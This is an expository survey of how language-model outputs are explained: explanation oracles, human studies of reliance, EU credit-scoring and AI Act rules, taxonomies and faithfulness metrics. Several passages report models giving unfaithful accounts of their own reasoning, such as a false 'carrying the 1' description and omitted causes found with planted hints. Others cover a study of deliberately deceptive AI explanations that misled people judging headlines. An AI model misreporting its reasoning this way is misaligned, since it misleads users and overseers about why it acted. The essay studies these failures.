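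An oracle may also base a plausible guess on the question itself, for example when asked whether the model took the user to be Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10%. When they asked one why a model had answered as it did about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names. They found such errors harder to recognize than an NLA's, because the answers fit the question. Their oracles used a single narrow set of questions, so a broader set might give better results.

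They also tried turning NLAs into oracles, which worked better than training a fresh copy of the model on the questions alone. But oracles first trained to reproduce the text leading up to an activation often did about as well with less compute. On one test, some of these oracles repeated the text instead of answering the question.

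## Studies of people who receive explanations, and what the law asks for

A description of a model's activations can help a researcher find faulty training data but mean nothing to a customer who wants to know why a bank turned her down. If explainability depends on the audience, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it, researchers have to test explanations on people. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers from the previous five years that reported such tests. They grouped the studies by whether they measured trust in the model, understanding of it, usability, or how well people performed when they worked with it.

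### Prediction, reliance and decisions

People's ratings of how much they trust or like an explanation may not reflect what they can do with it, so researchers often test whether people can predict the model's output. In a forward test, participants see a new input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual test, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output for an altered version of the input. Many papers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs, which is a looser condition than Lipton's.

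Other experiments measure reliance, which is how often people accept the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A third measure is the share of final decisions that are correct, ideally compared with the shares the person and the AI each get right alone.

For yes-or-no decisions, reliance determines accuracy. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and people accept a share r of its right advice and a share w of its wrong advice, then

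accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)(1 − w)

The table uses invented numbers for an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| What people see | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 90% | 40% | 84% |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 95% | 60% | 84% |
| Advice with an explanation that exposes errors | 95% | 20% | 92% |

The persuasive explanation makes people accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and in this example the gain and the loss cancel out. The AI's accuracy also matters, because people who accept all its advice are right exactly as often as it is. If the AI is much better at the task than they are, even an empty explanation will improve their decisions, as long as it persuades them to agree.

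### Predicting what a model will do

In several early prediction tests, participants had to predict a model's outputs for inputs they had already seen explained. This made the task too easy because a LIME explanation, for example, includes the model's predicted probability. In the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used different inputs for the explanations and the predictions, and compared people's predictions before and after they had seen explanations. They also balanced the model's correct and incorrect outputs so that participants could not do well just by giving the true answer.

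The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, for a total of 39 tests and over 2,100 predictions. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of a network's behaviour and predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, participants predicted 62.7% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 70.7% for the records. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added, with 95% confidence intervals.

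| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: scores for up to five inputs | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor: a rule that makes the output very likely | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype: the most similar known case | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary: edits that would change the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 |

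Only LIME on the income records had a clear effect. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Those are two significant results in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects, since the true benefit of the combined explanations for film reviews could be anywhere from about −7 to +15 points.

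Text may be harder because what a participant learns from one example seldom applies to the next. The income records all have the same few variables, so a participant who learns that the network gives weight to education can use this for every record. But two film reviews may share hardly any of the words that affected the output.

Participants also rated how well the explanations showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. Their ratings did not appear to predict which explanations helped in the counterfactual test. The combined explanations were among the highest rated but did not clearly help with either kind of data. This is a problem for any study that measures understanding by asking people whether they understand.

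Neither network was a language model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers found that such expectations were often wrong, and that more plausible explanations did not make them more accurate. In 2025, Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test to longer outputs. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), they found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

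Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models predict the explained model's answers instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can predict correctly without using the explanation. A capable model may answer the original question itself and guess that the explained model will give the same answer. Its success would then be weak evidence that the explanation could help a person.

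### Explanations that make people agree

A person who can't predict a model may still make better decisions with its help. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three datasets, using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

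Earlier studies reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone outperformed both people working alone and the best human-AI team. Participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so the improvement was not evidence that explanations helped them judge the advice.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which a total of 731 participants tried to find the way out of a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made it easy to verify the suggested exit, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A route through a maze is unusually easy to check, though, because anyone can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. Highlighted words or a list of internal features don't show whether an answer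 is right.

### When the explanation is fluent prose

Language models give reasons in the same confident style whether their answers are right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a model's help. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong, so they did worse on the questions the model got wrong.

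Participants relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are a useful warning, and training a model to write smoother explanations may remove them without making its answers more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues reported in January 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, which can be done without knowing how the model reached its answer.

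In another 2025 study, Danry and colleagues tested deliberately misleading explanations on 589 participants who judged news headlines. An AI that called a true headline false, or a false one true, misled people more when it gave a deceptive explanation than when it gave only the wrong label. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. They were less persuasive when their reasoning was logically invalid, so readers did check the argument to some extent, but they couldn't easily check its facts.

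In a study with 80 crowdworkers, first published in 2023, Si and colleagues compared a language model's explanations with a search engine as aids for checking claims. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when it was wrong. Showing them explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance. This gives some support to Sarkar's suggestion that chatbots should offer arguments for and against their answers. Even then, people did not do significantly better than with the search engine.

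Other remedies for over-reliance have a similar drawback, because someone who becomes more suspicious of all advice will also reject more of the good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested 400 people on logic questions from a law-school admission test and on estimating numbers from images. Participants first answered alone and then saw a model's advice, which came with a disclaimer, with uncertain parts highlighted, or without an explicit answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the model.

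The models in these experiments were weaker than today's, which changes what the results mean in practice. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a person who accepts every answer is also right 98% of the time, and few people could improve on that by reading explanations. An average over all cases then hides the few people the AI was wrong about, for whom an explanation matters most.

### The credit-scoring ruling

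One such person may be the woman whom court documents call CK. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally.

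According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment, the information CK received showed very good credit standing, but the profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Viennese court handling the case saw this as a clear sign that the information was false. It worried that the right would be useless if companies could give wrong explanations that nobody could check.

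An expert appointed by that court said CK would need the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data lead to the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

In *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because these would be neither concise nor intelligible. So a company that used a transformer could not comply by publishing the weights or a complete printout of the arithmetic.

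The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. This is a contrastive explanation, and a company can produce one by changing the input and running the model again, without examining the model's internals. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

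The ruling therefore requires reasons that are true and that a person can use to challenge a decision. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is only plausible. The ruling does not require an account of the model's internal mechanism, though a company might need one to be sure that its simple description is accurate. The Court interpreted EU law and left the decision in CK's case to the Viennese court.

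### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk, current text). It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, education, policing and access to essential services. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

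Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, a manager reads only the top ten, and the lack of a driving licence counts heavily against a rejected applicant. The wording of Article 86 suggests that she should be told all of this. The article does not mention parameters, internal features or circuits. The employer must give the explanation, but may have no access to the model's internals and so would have to rely on the model's stated reasons or on tests with altered applications.

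Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide one. Its main use is therefore probably for decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a contribution arguing that the article's practical impact may be limited for this reason. The consumer organization BEUC expects more of it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that the standard from CK's case also applies to Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful", and that an explanation must enable people to detect errors and make a complaint. BEUC wants official guidelines to confirm this.

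It is unclear when the right begins to matter. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, but only those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces in full.

However, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk have been postponed until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can yet use the right to an explanation. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The European Parliament and Council's regulation does not mention Article 86 where it explains the new dates.

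When the postponed rules begin to apply, the amended Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, the Act could leave a private lender's unchanged system outside Article 86 indefinitely.

### Holding models to the standard for people

Both laws require roughly the explanation a good official would give, and some philosophers think this is enough. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that people demand more of algorithms than of humans because they overestimate how transparent humans are. A judge justifies a sentence by citing facts and principles, and isn't expected to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithmic decisions should be justified at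 the same level, and that explanations of a system's inner workings are usually less helpful.

There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. In a 1977 experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position.

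The case for this standard is strong for most everyday uses of language models, because people can judge a recipe by its results and check a medical reason against the facts, as in the preeclampsia example. The reason then serves as an argument, which can be sound regardless of its source.

A person contesting a decision needs something more, because she has to challenge the reason that produced it. Suppose a bank's model lowers an applicant's score because of her postcode, but the explanation given is her short time in her current job. She proves that she has worked there for ten years, and the bank runs the model again and refuses her for a different stated reason. She could keep correcting such reasons without ever reaching the real one. If the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the explanation also conceals illegal discrimination. Experiments with planted hints show that language models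 do leave out causes of their answers.

A loan officer could hide the same prejudice, but people do not have to rely on officials' stated reasons. They can appeal to someone who decides the case afresh, question the official under oath, or look for patterns in many decisions. Treating models like human decision-makers would mean applying these checks to them as well. The checks matter more for a model that decides millions of cases, because a hidden factor can affect all of them.

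An investigator can also test a model by submitting the same application with fifty different postcodes and comparing the results. This wouldn't work with a loan officer, who would remember the first application, so it is reasonable to expect more of a model than of a person in this respect. The test can miss the postcode's effect if it matters only in combination with something else, such as age. The applicant also has to suspect the postcode before anyone tests it, which is hard if the only explanation she has is about her job. The expert in CK's case wanted her to see every factor and its value, not just the ones the company chose to mention.

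## Taxonomies written for language models, tested against the evidence

A rejected applicant, her employer and an outside investigator may each need a different explanation of the same output, and there are dozens of explanation methods. Since 2023, several surveys have organized the methods that apply to language models. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on explaining language models follows no single taxonomy and that the usual categories overlap. The surveys sort methods by very different rules, and each rule puts some methods in odd categories.

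### By training and by architecture

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts explanation methods by how people adapt a model to a task. In the fine-tuning paradigm, developers take a model such as BERT, typically with up to a billion parameters, and train it further on labelled examples. In the prompting paradigm, users describe the task in a prompt to a larger model, such as GPT-3 or GPT-4. Most of the familiar methods, including input attribution, attention maps and probes, are listed under fine-tuning. The prompting category covers questions that arose with larger models, such as how they learn from examples in a prompt and why they make things up.

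Influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected an output, fit awkwardly into the taxonomy. Zhao and colleagues put them in the fine-tuning branch, although Anthropic had already applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The fine-tuning and prompting paradigms have also merged, since developers now fine-tune nearly every chatbot before anyone prompts it.

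*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, June 2025) instead sorts methods by the model's architecture. A longer survey with the same main title (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) does the same. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a whole text at once. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 generate text using only earlier tokens. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 read the input with one part and write the output with another.

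Input attribution appears under all three architectures, so sorting by architecture does little to classify it. Attention methods are missing from the decoder-only branch but appear under the other two, even though heads in GPT-2 and Claude, both decoder-only models, have been among the main subjects of attention research. The decoder-only branch also includes least-to-most prompting, which makes a model split a problem into easier parts and solve them in order. This counts as an explanation method only if the written steps show how the model reached its answer, and experiments with planted hints give reason to doubt that they do.

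Nearly all the best-known chatbots would fall in the decoder-only branch, as would GPT-2 and Kimi K3. But most of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention, so they have no softmax weights to examine. For someone choosing an explanation method, this difference between GPT-2 and Kimi K3 matters more than the one between BERT and T5.

The two surveys also differ on ACDC, the program that searches for circuits automatically. It is listed as local in the June table and global in the September table. Both labels are understandable, because a circuit for completing dates covers more than one prompt but much less than the whole model.

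### By purpose and by part

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs*, sorted explanations by what they do for people. The three dimensions of their framework, TAXAL, cover how people understand an explanation (cognitive), how they use it (functional) and how faithful it is to the model's behaviour (causal). TAXAL keeps the definition of explainability from the 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues; Francisco Herrera co-wrote both papers. The table gives TAXAL's ratings.

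| Technique | Cognitive | Functional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | High | High | Medium |
| Gradients and attention | Medium | High | Medium |
| SHAP and LIME | Medium | High | High |
| Counterfactual explanations | Medium | Medium | High |
| Models built around readable concepts | High | Medium | High |
| Explanations through dialogue | High | High | Medium |

The high causal rating that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give SHAP and LIME is hard to justify. The methods' scores reflect real effects on the output, but SHAP did little better than chance in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues write elsewhere that these methods offer only approximate causality and may sacrifice faithfulness. They present the ratings as illustrative, and no technique gets a low rating on anything.

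Researchers who reverse-engineer models often sort their work by the size of the part they study, from neurons and features up to circuits and whole algorithms. Zhao and colleagues similarly sort global explanations, which cover what neurons, layers and larger modules have encoded. Attribution graphs are hard to place at a single level because they link features into a circuit. The levels may also not match how the model is organised, since some attention behaviours seem to be spread over several heads.

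*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts explanations by whether they are based on the words of the input, the knowledge inside the model, or training samples. This rule is closer to the questions people ask, and its groups match three of the four meanings of "why did the model say that?". The fourth, a request for a reason someone could act on, is again missing. A reason written by the model also doesn't clearly belong in any of the three groups.

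### Five explanations of "Austin"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and what an explanation of this reveals depends heavily on its category. Input attribution would probably give high scores to "capital", "state" and "Dallas", but the scores should also depend on which alternative "Austin" is compared with. "Dallas" should get most of the credit for "Austin" over "Sacramento", because both answers are state capitals, while "capital" should get most of the credit for "Austin" over "Texas". Neither set of scores would show whether the model had identified the state as an intermediate step.

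In the 2020 taxonomy, an explanation by example would be a case that the model represents similarly, perhaps the same sentence about a city in California. Zhao and colleagues also include altered inputs that change the answer, and training documents that influenced it. Training documents would come closest to showing where the model learned the fact. According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic found that the most influential documents captured the reasoning behind a query better in larger models, and that in smaller models they were often unrelated in meaning to the query.

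Someone could also fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to Haiku's outputs. One surrogate might look up each city in a table of cities and state capitals. Another might look up the city's state and then the state's capital. Both would give the same answer for every city, including "Austin" for Dallas, so comparing their outputs with Haiku's could never show which one works more like Haiku.

A circuit can help here because researchers can intervene on the intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, and the result favours the second surrogate, although the shortcut from Dallas to Austin means neither surrogate is quite right. The graph still doesn't show where the model learned any of this.

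If a user asked for a reason, the model would probably write that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is its capital. This would be close to the main path in the graph, and anyone could check the geography on a map. But Haiku's account of carrying the 1 sounded just as sensible and was false, and the wording of such replies doesn't show which are accurate.

All five explanations could be correct. A pupil doing homework needs only the written reason, but a developer trying to fix the model's geography errors would learn more from the circuit or the training documents.

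### Matching difficulties to categories

The next table matches each source of difficulty with the category of explanation that ought to address it. The choice of best method is a judgement about which has the strongest published tests, and some rows are debatable.

| Source of difficulty | Category that should address it | Best current method | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between inputs | Feature relevance (input attribution) | SLALOM for classifying short texts; otherwise, removing chosen words and running the model again | SLALOM predicts the effect of deletions better than additive scores do, but cannot represent "not good". Rerunning the model is reliable but answers only the question asked. |
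| Depth | Explanation of processing | Attribution graphs, checked by interventions on the original model | Researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts. The substitute model drifts further from the original with each layer. |
| Shared representation | Explanation of representation | Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, or descriptions of single neurons | Many features are easy to name, but some information is lost. Researchers disagree about how much neurons need separating at all. |
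| Scale | Explanation by simplification | Automated circuit search and neuron descriptions written by AI agents | Automation copes with the number of parts. Preserving one full prediction can still take up to 286,000 neurons. |
| Unwritten reasoning | Text explanation | Natural language autoencoders, with the Jacobian lens as a cross-check | Both have revealed unspoken steps that interventions confirmed. The autoencoders also invent details, and the lens misses information the model uses. |

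Scale differs from the other rows because it makes every other difficulty worse and no category really belongs to it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list "opacity and explainability at scale" as one of four axes for comparing methods. The other three are whether a method is local or global, whether it comes before or after training, and whether it needs access to the model's internals. Those three divide methods into groups, but scale is a problem that all the methods share.

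The rows of the table also overlap. Attribution graphs, which follow a decision through many layers, need features that untangle shared representations, and they hold attention weights fixed, which removes much of the interaction between inputs. A method can therefore do well on the difficulty it was designed for and still fail on a prompt that combines several. For example, explaining why a model discounted the word "good" after a long, sarcastic paragraph involves at least three of these difficulties.

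The taxonomies fit unwritten reasoning worst. A taxonomy that sorts explanations by form puts a chain of thought and a decoded activation in the same "text" category, although decoding is meant to find what the chain of thought leaves out. The two also need different checks, such as planted hints for chains of thought and edited descriptions for decoded activations.

Researchers study some of these categories much more than others. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% concerned concepts, including work on sparse autoencoders, 19% mechanistic interpretability and 18% input attribution, with some overlap. Only 2% concerned tracing outputs to training data, the only way to answer one of the basic questions about an output.

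### Vocabulary in 2026

The most basic challenge on the 2020 list, inconsistent vocabulary, remains. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had tried to separate interpretability, a passive property of a model, from explainability, the actions taken to clarify how the model works. Zhao and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Moshkovitz and colleagues reserve "interpretable" for models that are simple by design, but they had to search for both terms because researchers in mechanistic interpretability study complex models.

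Category names cause the same trouble. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists misleading names among the obstacles to building a taxonomy, but it classifies Anchors, which explain an output with a rule, as an example-based method. A reader who knows the 2020 scheme would look for them under simplification or local explanation.

The newer taxonomies have made progress on one distinction, between faithful and plausible explanations. The 2020 definition of explainability did not mention faithfulness, but the survey by Zhao and colleagues, both surveys by Palikhe's group and TAXAL treat it as a requirement. The three longer surveys also separate it from plausibility. TAXAL adds truthfulness, meaning that an explanation gets facts about the world right, and contrastivity, meaning that it shows why the model chose one output over another.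 These terms help describe what is wrong with the claim about carrying the 1, which is arithmetically true and plausible to readers but unfaithful to the model.

### Many metrics, no agreement

The 2020 survey asked for metrics, and researchers have since produced plenty. Two widely used ones come from DeYoung and colleagues (2019), who wanted to test whether a set of highlighted words r really accounts for a prediction on a text x. Palikhe and colleagues give them as

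comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

where p is the probability the model gives to its original output. A faithful set of words should have a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it ruins the prediction, and a low sufficiency score, because the words are enough by themselves. Suppose someone highlights "capital", "state" and "Dallas". If the probability of "Austin" is 0.98 for the full prompt, 0.01 without those words and 0.90 with nothing else, comprehensiveness is 0.97 and sufficiency is 0.08. Both are good scores. They would be just as good if the model had memorized a direct link between the two cities and never represented Texas, so they test which words mattered and leave the steps untested.

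Other tests that Palikhe and colleagues list under faithfulness measure something else. Ding and Koehn proposed checking whether a method's scores stay similar when a few words are replaced without affecting the model's decision, or when the method is applied to a smaller model that imitates the original. A method that always gave the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 would pass both checks perfectly, even though it ignores the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that faithfulness, stability, sanity checks and usefulness to people are different quantities, and that none can substitute for the others.

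Many researchers and practitioners don't test explanations carefully. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers, only 5% of which focused on deeper evaluation. Of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. A language model extracted these figures and agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of answers. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 77% and 11% is far too large to be a reading error.

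Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Nearly a quarter either hadn't checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were because the results matched their expectations, and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet about three-quarters found the explanations at least moderately helpful. People who had found them useless may have been less likely to respond, and satisfied users sometimes misunderstand what an explanation means.

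One objection is that practice usually comes before theory in machine learning. Neural networks improved for years before anyone could say why, so perhaps good explanation methods will lead to good definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that developers of neural networks could see accuracy rising on shared tests, while explanation research has no comparable measure of progress. This reply is convincing for methods meant to help people in general, but weaker for methods that produce claims an intervention can check, such as "replacing Texas with California will change the answer to Sacramento".

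### The price of readable models and short explanations

In 2020, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hoped that better explanation methods could cancel or even reverse the trade-off between performance and interpretability. That has not happened for language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but accept that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model. The nearest attempt, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, takes far too much computing power to replace ordinary models.

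Chains of thought once seemed to avoid the trade-off because they made models both more accurate and easier to follow. That advantage is shrinking as better models write out less of their reasoning.

Palikhe and colleagues also write that explanation techniques take extra computing power and sometimes make a model worse at its task. A method can make the model worse if it changes how the model works or what it writes. An attribution graph takes a lot of computing power to produce, but it doesn't change the model's answer.

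The fourth challenge was oversimplification. Researchers can now measure some of what a short explanation omits, for example with the completeness score for attribution graphs, but nobody has established what score a doctor or a judge would need.

The 2020 survey also cited findings from the social sciences that an explanation need only give the main causes. This assumes that there are a few main causes, which is sometimes true, as in the Texas example. But a preference that builds up from small adjustments in many layers may have no short list of causes, so any brief explanation would leave out most of what produced it.

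### Do taxonomies ignore whether an explanation is true?

A more serious criticism is that taxonomies sort explanations by their form without assessing whether they are true. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues trace this problem to the methods themselves in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024). The inventors of LIME, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so the method's own output determines which features count as important.

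Haufe and colleagues use suppressor variables, which help a model predict something they have no connection with, to show what can go wrong. Suppose a model estimates the weight of some fruit by subtracting the weight of the bowl from the reading on a scale. On average, the scale reads 800 grams and the bowl weighs 300. If the scale reads 900 and the bowl weighs 400, the fruit weighs 500 grams, which is also the average. If SHAP treats the two inputs as independent, it gives the reading a score of +100 and the bowl a score of −100.

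The score describes the model accurately, because entering a heavier bowl with the same reading would lower the estimate. But a reader might wrongly conclude that heavy bowls tend to hold less fruit. Haufe and colleagues report the same behaviour in LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations. A simple linear model has the problem too, so transparency doesn't prevent it. Something similar could happen in text, where a reviewer's name may have nothing to do with whether a film is good, yet help a model discount the word "amazing" from someone who uses it about everything.

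An explanation can be true of the model or true of the world. Haufe and colleagues mostly care about whether it is true of the world, since they want people to use explanations to make scientific discoveries or choose medical treatments. Someone contesting a decision needs an explanation that is true of the model. If a bank's model lowers her score because of her postcode, it matters little to her whether the postcode predicts default or merely corrects another variable. If a taxonomy doesn't separate these two kinds of truth, one of these people will end up with the wrong method.

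The criticism is fair of the sorting rules but less so of the surveys that use them. Palikhe and colleagues, for instance, classify attention maps by architecture but warn that different attention weights can give similar outputs. TAXAL goes further and makes faithfulness one of its three dimensions. However, its ratings come from judgement and do not cite a test for each technique, so readers could mistake a "High" rating, which is closer to an opinion, for a test result.

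A taxonomy could report how often a method has been right, on which models and for which kind of claim, but it could not certify individual explanations, because the same method can be right about one output and wrong about the next. For example, a natural language autoencoder correctly found a planned rhyme but also named a Korean chronicle that was not in the text.

### Choosing a method for a question

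The best defence of taxonomies is that people need help choosing an explanation method. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents had picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% mentioned rigorous research. Those who used input attribution reported 16 different techniques. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues argued that someone investigating a failure could choose between explanations of processing and explanations of representation based on the information they need. That advice is sensible even if the taxonomy doesn't establish whether any particular explanation is true.

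TAXAL turns the idea into steps: identifying who the explanation is for, deciding which dimension matters most to them, choosing a method, weighing the trade-offs and testing the result in use. Developers might get circuit traces, auditors counterfactuals and records, and patients a plain-language reason. A detail as simple as whether a method needs access to the model's internals can be just as helpful. Palikhe and colleagues included a column for this in their June table, from which an employer who rents a model through an interface could see that they can't use ACDC. The longer September survey dropped that column.

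Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe explanations as cognitively accessible when needed and causally faithful "when scrutiny requires it". Matching explanations to the audience also creates a risk, because a patient who gets only the accessible version cannot know that scrutiny was required. The ruling in CK's case requires even a simple explanation to be accurate.

A taxonomy also has to match the right method to the task. An auditor who followed TAXAL's ratings could choose SHAP to check whether an applicant's postcode has an effect, when trying other postcodes would take less computation and be more reliable. To prevent this, each entry would need to state what the method claims, what test could refute that claim and how the method has performed on that test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist, and Moshkovitz and colleagues propose one for new papers.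 An entry for attention weights might say that they show where a head draws information from, that this can be tested by changing the weights or the input, and that they ranked words worse than gradients did in models that had already mixed information between words.
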